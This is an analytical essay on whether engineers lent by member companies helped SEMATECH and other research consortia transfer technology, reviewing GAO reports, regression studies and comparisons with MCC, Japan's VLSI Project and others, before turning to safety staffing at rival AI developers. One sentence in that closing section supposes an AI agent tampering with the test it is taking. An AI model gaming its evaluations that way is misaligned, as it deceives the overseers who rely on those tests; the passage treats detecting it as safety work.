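How often a company built fabs also made a difference. According to Intel's figures in GAO's July 1992 report, building and equipping a fab for one-megabit memory chips cost $200 million in 1987 and 1988. A fab for the next generation cost $360 million in 1990 and 1991, and Intel put the two generations after that, also about three years apart, at $720 million and $1.5 billion. A company that built a fab for every generation would have a good opportunity to install new machines about every three years, while one that skipped a generation to save money would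 wait about six.

Most of SEMATECH's projects were due to finish in late 1991 or 1992. This schedule suited a company about to equip a fab for the 1993 generation better than one that had just paid for the 1990 generation. Some of the difference between members in 1992 was therefore probably due to when they would use the results, and it might have shrunk a few years later.

Companies could sometimes adjust their own schedules. An executive told GAO that his company had delayed choosing a key machine for three of its fabs so it could first evaluate an American model that SEMATECH had helped improve. A company would have had to follow the project fairly closely to know that waiting might be worthwhile.

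SEMATECH's trial of GCA steppers comes closest to a fair comparison between companies. SEMATECH invited every member to take part and chose four based on their proposals: Advanced Micro Devices, IBM, Motorola and National Semiconductor. The four companies tested 14 steppers of the same model on their production lines, and each could then buy its machines at their depreciated value. GAO reported that IBM bought all four of its steppers for $2.3 million, Advanced Micro Devices leased two and returned two, and Motorola and National Semiconductor were likely to buy theirs.

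All four companies had volunteered and had already found room for the machines, so resistance and the lack of a new fab probably don't explain the difference. Advanced Micro Devices tested as many machines as IBM but adopted half as many, and it may have needed only two steppers. Counting only adopted machines would make it seem half as receptive as IBM.

### Did anyone refuse to listen?

Engineers sometimes reject an idea because it came from somewhere else, a habit known as the "not invented here" syndrome. Cohen and Levinthal think expertise can cause it. When everyone in a group shares the same specialized language, they work well together but may lose the ability to take in outside knowledge. If they are right, a company's least receptive department could be one of its most expert. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that this shared language may explain an earlier finding that project groups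 talk less to outsiders the longer their members have worked together.

In GAO's reports, no company said that its own people had rejected good results. This is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because a manager explaining a poor return to a federal auditor would find it easier to blame the projects, the suppliers or the timing than colleagues.

The closest a member came to admitting a problem with internal communication was when it told GAO that each of its fabs had its own customized system for tracking production and collecting data, so the fabs had little opportunity to share information. The member was explaining why it wanted common software standards, and it did not say that anyone had resisted SEMATECH's results. But an improvement adopted at one of its fabs would have been hard to spread to the others, so an executive who said that his company had adopted something may have meant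 a single fab.

Members and SEMATECH tried to improve absorption mostly by getting the right people's attention. GAO credited senior executives with making SEMATECH more visible inside their companies, and considered their commitment critical in persuading companies to change how they dealt with suppliers. In late 1990 SEMATECH asked members to assess its list of 57 active projects and passed their comments to the project managers. One company replied that 36 were adequately defined and 15 needed better definition, and did not evaluate the other six. To answer in such detail, it must have had people who knew enough to judge most of the program. Nobody compared what companies used before and after such efforts, so it is unclear whether they worked.

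Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and collaborative research*, put more weight on SEMATECH's goals. They write that its original goal of developing next-generation manufacturing technology proved hard to achieve, while more modest work on generic technology and equipment suppliers produced significant tangible results. The member companies were much the same before and after this change in goals, so if they made better use of the later work, the program was probably a larger obstacle in the early years than their attitude.

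That inference is not conclusive, because the members had also had several more years to learn how to use a consortium. The study is also not independent of the other evidence here, because Mowery was one of its three authors and Grindley had also written about SEMATECH with its chief executive, William Spencer.

### The three companies that left

GAO lists LSI Logic and Micron as having withdrawn in 1992, and Harris followed in 1993. Members had to give two years' notice, so accounts may differ depending on whether they date the announcement or the exit. Harris and LSI Logic had told GAO they were disappointed because they were more interested in SEMATECH's original plan to raise yields and cut costs through better manufacturing methods than in work with suppliers on next-generation equipment.

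The shift they objected to was large. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that SEMATECH would spend more than 60 percent of that year's $200 million budget on equipment programs rather than on its own production line. GAO's figure of 48 percent for the same year covered only outside research, which may explain the difference. Bill George, a Motorola executive who became SEMATECH's chief operating officer that March, arrived with a notebook in which he had titled one page "Reasons we should have a fab."

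The trouble, then, was probably SEMATECH's agenda. It changed after Harris and LSI Logic joined, leaving them paying for a program they hadn't signed up for. They might have made good use of research on yields if SEMATECH had done more of it.

SEMATECH was still working on manufacturing methods in 1991. According to GAO's July 1992 report, this area accounted for $9.8 million of the $32.9 million in salaries that SEMATECH paid its technical employees in 1991, more than any other area and over twice as much as lithography. Two of the seven executives interviewed that year said their companies were using tools and methods for controlling defects and managing yield. If other members found such results useful, Harris and LSI Logic may instead have been slower to look for them or less able to apply them. It would also have been more comfortable for the two companies to tell GAO that SEMATECH had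 changed direction than to say that their own fabs had failed to use its work.

The salary figures can't settle the matter, because the area called "manufacturing methods" may have included much work on evaluating equipment. The LSI Logic executive's account is more helpful. He was one of the seven GAO interviewed between October 1990 and March 1991, all of whom said that SEMATECH's results had improved their companies' operations. LSI Logic had apparently absorbed something and still decided that it wasn't worth the dues, and weak receptivity alone can't easily explain that decision.

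He and six other executives had told the auditors that they were generally satisfied with SEMATECH's research priorities, which also complicates the explanation based on its agenda. About a year later, his company said it would have preferred different priorities. He may have been polite to the auditors, or the people who paid the company's dues may have disagreed with him, the engineer who sat on the board. Either way, the other six executives' praise deserves some caution.

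Micron's reasons for leaving in 1992 are harder to establish, because it did not answer GAO's questions. It signed an agreement that year with the Japanese company NEC to supply and market memory chips, but Advanced Micro Devices, IBM and Texas Instruments also had foreign partners, and they stayed. The best clue is a later report in Semiconductor Digest (2007) that Micron had returned to join only SEMATECH's manufacturing initiative, which worked on reducing the cost of each wafer and chip. A spokesperson said the initiative's goals were "better aligned for our business needs." One would expect this if Micron had left over SEMATECH's agenda, although its needs may have changed in those 15 years.

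Motorola's dispute with SEMATECH makes it more convincing that members absorbed more when the research agenda matched their interests. Motorola had reported in 1992 that it was at least breaking even on its membership, and it had changed its equipment purchases more than almost any other member, so it plainly knew how to use SEMATECH's results. But in 1998, according to Tech Monitor, it gave notice that it would leave in two years unless SEMATECH brought its research closer to Motorola's interests. At the time, Motorola was paying $20 million a year and had 20 people on site.

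Motorola may have been bargaining, since it attached a condition to its notice and had two years to change its mind. A small member could not bargain as effectively, even though each company had one vote on the board, because SEMATECH could replace $1 million in dues much more easily than $20 million.

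## Do the benefits show in the members' research spending and returns?

If SEMATECH's results were useful to its members, the benefits might appear in their financial accounts, which were not written to persuade Congress. Irwin and Klenow checked this using Compustat, a database of company financial reports. They estimated that membership had led companies to cut their research spending by about $300 million a year in total, and they took this as a sign that SEMATECH was working.

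### More research, or the same research for less

Irwin and Klenow tried to distinguish between two explanations of what SEMATECH did. Under the first, which they call the commitment hypothesis, compulsory dues got companies to pay for research that each would otherwise have left to others because it helps rivals almost as much as the company that does it. Members would then spend more on research than before. The increase could be no larger than the dues, which came to 1 percent of a company's sales, or about $100 million a year for all the members together.

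Under the sharing hypothesis, the companies had been doing much of the same work separately. If 14 companies each spend $1 million finding out whether a new etching machine is reliable, one good test in Austin could give them the same knowledge for $13 million less.

The difference between the two hypotheses mattered for public policy. Irwin and Klenow thought that under the commitment hypothesis SEMATECH needed its government subsidy to keep its members, because companies can leave a consortium that makes them pay for other people's benefits. They saw no such case for a subsidy under the sharing hypothesis, because companies already have an incentive to save money.

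### The comparison with non-members

The data contain 689 annual observations of 71 American companies between 1970 and 1993. Only 6 of the 14 founding members are included: Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. Irwin and Klenow searched for companies whose main business was semiconductors, so IBM and AT&T are missing. The company was a SEMATECH member at the time in only 32 of the observations.

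Members' average research spending rose from 10.5 percent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 percent afterward. Non-members' spending rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent, but some of that increase could have come from young, research-heavy companies entering the industry. Irwin and Klenow therefore used a regression that controlled for each company's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age, and industry-wide changes in each year. They found that members spent less on research than these factors would predict, by between 1.0 and 1.8 percent of sales.

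The paper's dollar estimate of about $290 million comes from applying a 1.4-point reduction in research spending as a share of sales to the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion. It covers only the members in the data, not all 14, and it is rough. The paper's first estimate of the reduction was 1.3 points with a standard error of 0.49, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 points, or from $70 million to $470 million.

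The method only compares members with non-members. If SEMATECH alarmed non-members into doing more research, the regression would show the same gap even if no member had saved anything. Companies also chose whether to join. Irwin and Klenow controlled for lasting differences between companies, but a company that joined because it already planned to spend less would still look like one that SEMATECH had helped.

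They also asked all 14 current and former members what had happened to their total research spending. Of the five that replied, two said SEMATECH had let them spend less by making their research more efficient, and three said it had made no difference because the dues had come out of an unchanged budget. None reported an increase, which counts somewhat against the commitment hypothesis, but most of the replies don't support a large saving either.

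### How useful was a dollar spent in Austin?

Irwin and Klenow's model starts from what they call effective research, the amount that determines how much a company learns. For one member company it is

RE = RI + (1 + λ) × θ × RS

where RI is the company's own research, RS is the total that all members pay into SEMATECH, and λ is the subsidy rate, which is 1 if the government matches every dollar. The usefulness factor θ differs between companies. If it is 0.2 for Intel, a dollar spent at SEMATECH is worth as much to Intel as 20 cents of its own research.

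Suppose the 14 members are the same size and each pays 1 percent of its sales in dues. Together they pay 14 percent of one company's sales, and the matching subsidy doubles this to 28 percent. If each dollar of SEMATECH research replaces θ dollars of a member's own, the company can cut its own research by 28θ percent of sales and keep the same effective research. After it pays its dues, its total research spending falls by 28θ − 1 percent of sales. Irwin and Klenow's calculation agrees with this. Members had been spending about 10 percent of sales on research, so their own research would have disappeared if θ had reached 10/28, or 0.36. It plainly hadn't, so θ must have been well below that.

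The estimated fall of 1.4 points makes it possible to work out θ:

28θ − 1 = 1.4, so θ = 2.4/28 ≈ 0.086

A dollar spent in Austin would then have replaced about 8.6 cents of research at each company, or about $1.20 across all 14. The lowest and highest estimates give a range of 7 to 10 cents per company. At 8.6 cents, members would have saved only 0.2 percent of sales after paying their dues if there had been no subsidy.

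The formula treats SEMATECH's members as far more alike than they were. The six in the data had average sales of about $3.5 billion in 1991, and dues were capped at $15 million per company. Together they paid at most $90 million, or 0.4 percent of their sales rather than 1 percent. If their total research fell by $300 million, their own research fell by up to $390 million, an average of $65 million each. SEMATECH was spending about $200 million a year, so by this calculation each dollar it spent replaced roughly a third of a dollar of the average company's own research, nearly four times as much as the formula suggests.

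Neither figure can apply to every member, because a company with a research budget of $10 million can't cut it by $65 million, or by the $17 million that a factor of 0.086 would imply. Irwin and Klenow suggest that larger companies may have had higher factors because they had more control over SEMATECH's program, and that the companies that left may have had low ones. They also need the factor to vary to explain why so many companies never joined, since if it were the same for every company, all but the smallest should have wanted the savings.

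### When a company needs its own research to use SEMATECH's

In this model, a company can close part of its laboratory and rely on SEMATECH's work instead. But if Cohen and Levinthal are right about absorptive capacity, the company may need the laboratory to understand what SEMATECH sends it.

Take a company that spends $100 million on its own research and has a usefulness factor of 0.1. SEMATECH's $200 million adds $20 million, for $120 million of effective research. If the company needs only $100 million, the model says it can cut its own spending to $80 million. But suppose the engineers it lets go were the ones who tested SEMATECH's results on its machines, and without them the factor falls to 0.07. SEMATECH's work is now worth only $14 million to the company, which has $94 million of effective research and has cut too far. (These figures are invented.)

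A sensible company would foresee this and keep more of its engineers. Its research spending would then fall only slightly, and the calculation above would give it a low usefulness factor. A company that got nothing from SEMATECH might show the same small fall. Savings on research are therefore a poor measure of how much a member absorbed, and may have been smallest at the companies that absorbed the most.

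Irwin and Klenow acknowledge that their analysis becomes more complicated if the two kinds of research are not substitutes. Kenneth Flamm and Qifei Wang, in their 2003 reassessment for the National Academies, think the problem is more serious, because there is no evidence that the two kinds are substitutes. They describe two companies that must each finish the same three preliminary projects before starting a product of their own. Suppose the preliminary work costs $60 million in total, each company's own project costs $30 million, and each product would bring in $80 million. A company working alone would spend $90 million to earn $80 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $60 million, so both go ahead and their combined research spending rises from nothing to $120 million.

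Flamm and Wang also object to the conclusion about subsidies. Companies that commit to joint research may spend less in total if little of their knowledge leaks to rivals, so a fall in spending doesn't rule out commitment. And an invention can be worth more to society than to its inventor even when nobody copies it, which could justify a subsidy for shared research too. Irwin and Klenow may still have been right about what SEMATECH did, but the direction of the change in spending isn't enough to show it.

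### What happened when others ran the numbers again

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. They say the estimates for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets were switched in Irwin and Klenow's table. Switching them back makes little difference to the $300 million figure, because the estimates for sales would then run from 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points.

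A second correction matters more. The published table gives one of these estimates as −1.04, but Flamm and Wang say it should be −0.0104, which is practically zero. The digits are the same, so somebody probably misplaced a decimal point, though it isn't certain who. Flamm and Wang found similarly small effects in some parts of the sample. But they give the same standard error as the original table, 0.56, as they would if they had converted the estimate to different units and forgotten to convert the error.

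They were also concerned that Irwin and Klenow had compared dissimilar companies. Only 11 of the 71 were chipmakers with a broad range of products, including all six members. Another 27 made a narrower range of integrated circuits, 10 designed chips but did not make them, and 11 made only simple parts such as single transistors. The remaining 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Intel's research budget may have changed differently from a transistor maker's for reasons unrelated to SEMATECH.

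Flamm and Wang therefore repeated the regression on companies that were more similar, then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998. The table shows the estimated effect of membership on research spending, in percentage points of sales, with standard errors in parentheses. The weighted estimates give more influence to companies with more assets.

| Companies compared | Data to | Unweighted | Weighted |
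|---|---|---|---|
| All 71 original companies | 1993 | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) |
| Broad chipmakers only | 1993 | −0.21 (0.90) | −1.29 (1.14) |
| Broad and narrow chipmakers | 1993 | −0.68 (0.71) | −1.52 (0.55) |
| The same, plus chip designers | 1993 | +0.07 (0.80) | −1.21 (0.52) |
| Broad chipmakers only, larger sample | 1998 | +1.24 (0.74) | −2.28 (0.92) |
| Broad, narrow and designers, larger sample | 1998 | −6.53 (8.47) | −3.70 (1.37) |

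The weighted estimates are all negative, and most are statistically significant. The unweighted ones are mostly close to zero or too imprecise to mean much. If both sets are right, the larger members may have saved on research while the smaller ones did not, as one would expect if large companies found SEMATECH more useful. With only six or seven members in the data, though, the weighted result could depend on one or two companies.

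Flamm and Wang also used a method better suited to data in which each year's spending depends on the last. Most of those estimates were again negative, but for the period before 1998 they were too imprecise to rule out an effect of zero. Flamm and Wang concluded that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat, and that their model did not fit the data well. Flamm had told the National Research Council symposium that the difference between members and non-members was approximately zero. He added that even a fall in spending would not show whether SEMATECH had been worthwhile.

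### Profits and productivity

Many of the benefits that members described to GAO, such as fewer defects and more reliable machines, would have lowered the cost of making chips but might never have affected a research budget. Irwin and Klenow cite a 1992 press report that Intel, which paid SEMATECH about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production. That estimate is about as large as the research savings they calculated for all the members in their data.

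Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership raised companies' profits by 5 to 7 percentage points of sales compared with non-members. The sharing hypothesis would explain only about 1.4 points of this, since saving 1.4 percent of sales on research should raise profits by about the same amount. The rest could have come from cheaper production, or from the growing importance of microprocessors, which Intel, a member, made and most non-members did not. When Irwin and Klenow measured profits against assets instead of sales, the estimated effect shrank to between 2 and 5 points.

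Price-adjusted sales per worker at member companies grew an average of 13.1 percent a year after 1988, up from 9.6 percent before, while growth at non-members hardly changed. But this measure varies so much from year to year that the regression could not distinguish a large benefit from none. Irwin and Klenow found no clear effect on investment in plants and equipment either.

### Asking the members what it was worth

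In *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, Link, Teece and Finan (1996) took a more direct approach. They asked member companies what the results were worth from a sample of projects SEMATECH had completed by April 1993, then calculated the members' internal rate of return. This is the annual interest rate at which the benefits would repay the costs. For example, a company that pays $10 million and gets back $15 million a year later has earned 50 percent.

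The reliability of the estimated rate of return depends on the companies' answers, and Flamm and Wang point out that members had never consistently tracked what SEMATECH was worth to them. When a company would not guess at the value of a benefit, the study counted it as zero, so Link and his colleagues thought their result was probably too low. Using completed projects could have made it too high, because members' dues also paid for projects that failed or that SEMATECH abandoned. The study did not try to measure gains outside the consortium.

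The lack of records seems to have been partly deliberate. Link and Finan (1997) write in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research* that consortium managers and member companies had avoided such evaluations because they expected them to be cumbersome and not rigorous enough. If a company doesn't record when a fab adopts a new method, it can hardly work out years later what the method earned.

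Share prices are another possible measure of the benefits. In a 1996 dissertation that Flamm and Wang summarize, John Brendan Horrigan studied how they moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. The announcements had a strong positive effect on the share prices of members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but little effect on those of members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel. Irwin and Klenow's data include only members that mainly sold chips, so their study may have missed the companies that gained most. However, share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors could not know whether a fab would use the results.

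SEMATECH later claimed far larger benefits. When the consortium was almost 20 years old, its strategist Randy Goodall told a conference that it gave members a 540 percent annual return on investment and had delivered $2 billion in value in the previous five years, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model*. If both figures cover the same period and the $2 billion is what members gained after costs, members were paying about $74 million a year. That is believable, but Goodall didn't explain how the benefits were valued, and he was recommending SEMATECH's model to other industries.

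The claim also describes a later SEMATECH that differed from the one engineers joined in 1988. Flamm (2009) explains in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* that this later SEMATECH mainly coordinated research and set standards, and that most of its technology projects took place elsewhere. It also received large subsidies from Texas and New York, so a return calculated only on members' dues would include benefits that the two states had helped pay for.

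Flamm and Wang thought the only certainty was that many members must have found SEMATECH worthwhile, because they kept paying after the federal subsidy ended. That decision is better evidence than a survey because it cost the companies money. It shows that the remaining members expected benefits worth more than their dues, but the companies most likely to disagree had already left.

### The assignees' share

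None of these studies can isolate the benefit that came from assignees. Irwin and Klenow's regression treats membership as a yes-or-no variable. Members sent engineers to Austin, but at the same time they got reports, workshops, early access to machines and a say in the research program, so the estimate covers the combined effect of all of these.

Using the number of assignees each company sent instead of membership would not have helped much, because the companies that sent the most were also the largest. The study of completed projects also has difficulty isolating the assignees' contribution. If a fab bought an improved etcher and a returned assignee got it working in half the usual time, a manager could say what the etcher was worth but would have to guess how much of that was due to the assignee.

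Lending engineers to SEMATECH might have lowered a member's reported research spending even if they brought back nothing the company could use. SEMATECH reimbursed assignees' salaries, so a company that didn't replace the engineers it lent, and subtracted the reimbursement in its accounts, would have reported less research of its own. The effect would have been small, because SEMATECH's salaries for all its technical employees came to $32.9 million in 1991, about a ninth of the $300 million. But it would have appeared in a regression as a saving from shared research.

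## Did other consortia fare better or worse with borrowed staff?

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, hired most of its researchers directly. By the early 1990s its members included eight of SEMATECH's 14 founders: Advanced Micro Devices, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR and Rockwell. If the same companies used SEMATECH's results more readily than MCC's, borrowed staff might be the reason. MCC had a reputation for slow technology transfer, but other differences between the two consortia could also explain that.

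### Why MCC hired outsiders

Companies founded MCC in 1982, largely in response to a Japanese government project on artificial intelligence. Bobby Inman, a retired admiral and former CIA official, was its first chief executive. About 20 companies owned it and paid nearly all of its budget of roughly $55 million a year. It worked on software, computer-aided design, new kinds of computers and chip packaging.

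Members were originally supposed to supply about three-quarters of the researchers, partly because people on loan would speed up technology transfer. By the mid-1980s only about 40 percent had come from members, and outsiders ran six of the seven projects. Inman said companies always tended to send whoever was available instead of their best people, and that some had undoubtedly paid their best researchers to stay. Some companies also feared losing trade secrets. Inman therefore recruited elsewhere.

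Forty percent of the 188 researchers MCC had at one point is about 75 people, or fewer than four per owner. SEMATECH had an average of 14 assignees per member in 1989. Some of the 75 may have resigned from their companies to join MCC, so even fewer may have eventually returned.

If Inman was right, MCC's staffing resulted partly from how its members behaved. A company that won't part with a good researcher may also be slow to read MCC's reports or try its software. MCC might then have had trouble transferring its results even if Inman had accepted everybody the members offered him.

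### How much of MCC's work did members use?

The early signs were good. In December 1985 the trade magazine Electronics (1985) reported that MCC was ahead of schedule and that satisfied members were increasing their funding. Nine months later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inman to Leave Joint High-Tech Research Effort*, some researchers were beginning to feel pressure from the members to transfer useful technology faster. By 1987 three owners, Allied-Signal, Unisys and Lockheed, had said they would leave. The Los Angeles Times' *MCC High-Tech Consortium Selects New Chief* described MCC as only beginning to deal with the problem of turning its research into members' products. (Lockheed was on a list of members published in 1992, so it must have changed its mind or come back.)

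In its first decade, MCC spent $500 million, received 117 patents, licensed 182 technologies and published more than 2,400 technical reports, according to Nintil's *R&D Consortia*, a blog post that summarizes a 1994 book on MCC by David Gibson and Everett Rogers. Ham and colleagues count 89 patents for SEMATECH between 1989 and 1996, though it had more than three times the money. MCC's licenses don't show that companies used its technologies, because a license only permits use and some went to universities.

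The National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) says that technology transfer from MCC "appears to have been hindered" by its large proportion of direct hires, and that the staff on loan to SEMATECH may have been that consortium's most important asset in technology transfer. It offers no measurements for either claim. It also reports that MCC's charter emphasized long-term, high-risk research in projects of 6 to 10 years, and that some members worried about how little they could commercialize.

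A six- to ten-year project that began in 1983 would have finished between 1989 and 1993, so the companies that decided to leave by 1987 could hardly have been judging finished work, whoever had done it. Some observers had doubted as early as 1985 that MCC could get its technology into its members' operations. Their doubts deserve more weight than an explanation found afterward, but anyone who had noticed the length of the projects could have predicted the same complaints.

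### The studies of transfer at MCC

Gibson and several colleagues studied MCC's relations with its members for years. In *R&D consortia and technology transfer*, Gibson, Smilor and Avery (1989) examined how MCC differed from its member companies, including in its values. In *Technology transfer in multi-organizational environments*, Smilor and Gibson (1991) used interviews, archives and a survey to argue that transfer depends mainly on communication, distance, equivocality and motivation.

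Suppose a chip designer at Harris might use a layout program written at MCC. Communication is good if she can talk to the programmer instead of waiting for a report. Distance is partly physical and partly cultural, and it is large if the programmer wants to publish a paper while the designer has to finish a chip by June. Equivocality is high if neither of them can tell how Harris could use the program. The designer's motivation depends partly on whether anyone will reward her for trying it.

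Sung and Gibson, in *Knowledge and Technology Transfer*, describe a 61-question survey at MCC. Its target group was 430 people, including MCC's scientists and managers, assignees, and the members' directors and technical advisers. Of these, 146 (34 percent) replied. Person-to-person contact got the highest average score, 5.66, just ahead of how concrete the technology was, at 5.57.

The second-lowest score, 3.13, went to having a product champion, someone who pushes for a new technology. This fits poorly with the theory behind SEMATECH's program, because returned assignees were supposed to be champions at their own companies. However, Sung and Gibson don't explain whether a low score means that respondents thought champions unimportant or had seen few of them.

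Sung and Gibson also sorted the respondents into four groups. All four conditions favored transfer for 38 of them, and none did for 31. Another 32 reported clear technology and a shared culture but poor communication and little motivation. The largest group, 45 people, had good communication and motivation but faced a cultural gap and technology that was hard to apply.

Borrowed staff could plausibly help with communication and distance, because an assignee is a personal contact who already knows how the company works. They could do less about technology whose use was unclear, a problem for 76 of the 146 respondents.

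The survey can't show whether any of this affected the results. Sung and Gibson acknowledge having no measure of successful transfer. They also give the sample size as 146 in most places but 78 in their list of limitations. They surveyed both assignees and direct hires but don't compare the two groups' answers, which would have been the most useful comparison here. The two papers also don't independently confirm the four factors, since Gibson worked on both and the questionnaire grew out of his earlier case studies with Smilor.

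### Japan's VLSI Project

The best-known success with borrowed staff came before either American consortium. From 1976 to 1980, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba lent researchers to a joint laboratory under Japan's Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) Project, which aimed to put far more transistors on a chip. The laboratory had about 100 researchers, but the companies did most of the project's work in their own laboratories. Ham and colleagues put the budget at about $70 million a year, 40 percent of it publicly funded, while Nintil puts the total at $312 million, half of it publicly funded.

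This arrangement probably made it easier for companies to use what their researchers brought back. A researcher returning to Hitachi would find colleagues who had been working on related problems, so the company had kept up its absorptive capacity while she was away.

Nintil, following Gibson and Rogers, calls the project the first success after about 40 failed consortia sponsored by Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry. It credits generous funding, an actual laboratory rather than a scattered program, and good timing, because new methods of drawing circuits with X-rays and electron beams were almost ready for industry. Since the project both borrowed researchers from rival companies and housed them together, it is unclear which mattered more to its success.

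Ham and colleagues say the Japanese companies were coerced into collaborating in the 1970s. If so, the project avoids one of the difficulties with MCC, because the loans were not simply a sign that the companies were already eager to cooperate. (A ministry can press a company to send researchers, but it will find it harder to make sure they are the best ones.)

It is less certain that the VLSI Project caused Japan's rise in memory chips, though many people gave it some of the credit. Japan's state telephone company, NTT, sponsored chip projects at the same time, and Ham and colleagues call the VLSI Project's direct effects on competitiveness "far from clear." The rise in market share is also not evidence of what any returning researcher changed.

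### Borrowed engineers and empty fabs

The two consortia that prepared the industry for 300-millimeter wafers in the late 1990s relied heavily on borrowed staff. SEMATECH's International 300mm Initiative (I300I) filled about 90 percent of its technical posts with assignees. At Selete, its Japanese counterpart, engineers from the ten member companies did most of the equipment evaluations in a clean room at a Hitachi laboratory.

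Their work was also close to practical use. I300I tested suppliers' machines for up to six months at a time, while Selete tested them for up to nine months and helped improve them. Chipmakers had predicted seven 300-millimeter pilot lines for 1998, yet by that year no member had one running. Chipmakers had also put off high-volume production from 2000 to 2002.

Ham and colleagues attribute the delay partly to suppliers that had not delivered all the machines and partly to an industry slump. Engineers had also found ways to fit more chips on the old wafers, which made the new ones less urgent. Texas Instruments had built a fab that stood empty while the company waited for a complete set of tools. An assignee who returned to a member company in 1998 might have had nowhere to use an extensive knowledge of 300-millimeter equipment.

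Samsung's choice suggests that companies still valued such assignments. It left I300I at the end of 1997, citing the Asian financial crisis, but by mid-1998 it had placed several assignees at Selete. It sent them even though it owned no share in Selete and had no formal say in its research, and even though the clean room belonged to a competitor.

### Consortia that lent few people

The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), which chipmakers founded in 1982, paid universities to do its research. A company could send an employee to work in a university laboratory for three months to a year, but most of the researchers were professors and graduate students. Each contract had a mentor, an engineer at a member company who followed the project and could point out problems that mattered to industry.

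According to Nintil, SRC started with 11 companies and a budget of $7 million, and by 1993 it had 24 members and $36 million. SEMATECH supplied 28 percent of the 1993 budget, and other industry sources supplied 69 percent, or about $25 million. Companies were therefore paying more than three times the original budget for a program with little borrowed staff. This doesn't prove that they used the research, because they may have been paying mainly to train graduates they could hire. But it suggests that a consortium can be worth joining even if it borrows few people.

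Most American consortia also made little use of borrowed staff. Majewski (2004) studied the contracts of joint research ventures in *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D* and found that direct competitors were more likely to outsource the research. She concluded that many consortia are organized to avoid spillovers, the leakage of one member's knowledge to another. In Nintil's summary of her work, only 6 percent of the sample belonged to the group built around exchanging personnel, and 15 percent let scientists and engineers move between companies' facilities.

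If so few ventures exchange staff, the ones that do are probably unusual in other ways. Their members may trust one another more, or have less to lose from a leak. Comparing ventures with and without borrowed staff would then partly measure those differences.

### imec and the National Semiconductor Technology Center

Imec, an independent research center in Leuven, Belgium, combines permanent researchers with borrowed staff. Rival chipmakers pay to join its programs and can send engineers, known as industrial residents, to work there. In principle this solves a problem SEMATECH had, because the permanent researchers can keep a project going when a resident leaves. Companies have kept joining for decades, which suggests that they find imec worth the money, but this is weak evidence about how well the resident arrangement works, because members also get access to imec's equipment and results.

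The United States considered returning to SEMATECH's approach after the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $11 billion for semiconductor research. The Act called for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, and CSIS urged the new center to use company assignees as SEMATECH had, warning that this would work only if companies sent their top people. One former assignee quoted by CSIS said that people in the lithography program also had to make sure that member companies got the information they needed. By that account, assignees had duties to all the members during the assignment, as well as to one company afterward.

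The center offers little evidence so far about how well borrowed staff work. In August 2025 the Commerce Department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the nonprofit that operated the center, arguing that the previous administration had set Natcast up unlawfully. Good assignees might have made the center more useful to its members, but they could not have protected it from a dispute over Natcast's legal status.

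### Staffing or distance from use?

| Consortium | Borrowed staff | Length of stay | Where they worked | Distance from use | Evidence of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI Project | Researchers from five rivals in the joint laboratory | Up to 4 years | Joint laboratory; most work stayed in company laboratories | Medium | Japanese companies later led in memory chips, but the project's part is unclear |
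| MCC | About 40% of researchers in the mid-1980s | Not given | Neutral site | 6 to 10 years | Many licenses, but members complained of slow results |
| SEMATECH | More than half of technical staff | Typically 2 years | Neutral site and suppliers' plants | Short, especially after 1989 | Members reported using methods and machines |
| I300I | About 90% of technical posts | Not given | SEMATECH's site and suppliers' plants | Short in theory, then delayed | No 300mm pilot lines by 1998 |
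| Selete | Members' engineers did most evaluations | Not given | Mostly a Hitachi laboratory | Short in theory, then delayed | No 300mm pilot lines by 1998 |

SEMATECH borrowed more of its staff than MCC did and seems to have had more success with transfer. But it also worked on problems closer to the factory, spent almost four times as much each year and had only chipmakers as founding members. MCC's members included Boeing, Eastman Kodak and 3M, whose needs had much less in common. Any of these differences, alone or together, could explain the outcome. Adding the other three consortia doesn't help much, because each differs in other ways, such as the ministry's pressure in Japan or the slump of the late 1990s.

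The missing cases would be more informative. A consortium that did ten-year research with mostly borrowed staff would show whether assignees can transfer work that is far from practical use, and one that improved factory equipment with mostly permanent employees would show whether that work needs assignees.

Comparing a single consortium at different times is more informative than comparing different consortia, because more of the other conditions stay the same. SEMATECH relied on assignees both before and after it shifted its focus to equipment in 1989. If members made better use of the later results, the kind of work probably mattered more than who did it, although the share of assignees also rose somewhat.

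By the early 1990s, MCC was putting more emphasis on short-term projects and incremental improvements, according to the National Academies. This change could help test the staffing explanation. If transfer improved while MCC was still hiring most of its researchers directly, the length of its early projects was probably the larger obstacle. If transfer didn't improve, the staffing explanation would look much stronger. The eight companies that belonged to both consortia could best judge, since they could have compared how many results from each had reached their own operations.

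## What does this record imply for placing safety staff across rival AI developers?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete much as the chipmakers did, and each employs engineers who try to keep its systems from doing harm. Suppose an engineer at Anthropic finds a way to detect when an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) tampers with the test it is taking. OpenAI has the same problem and could learn her method in several ways.

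If AI developers copied SEMATECH, Anthropic and OpenAI would both lend engineers to a neutral laboratory, where an Anthropic engineer who had developed a safety method would meet her OpenAI counterparts. The companies could instead let an outside body embed evaluators in each of them to test its models or review its safety practice. OpenAI would then learn of her method only through what the evaluators published or advised. Or Anthropic could send her to work inside OpenAI for a while. SEMATECH's history is direct evidence only about the neutral laboratory, but most of what AI developers arranged in 2026 involved embedded evaluators.

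### What the developers had arranged by November 2026

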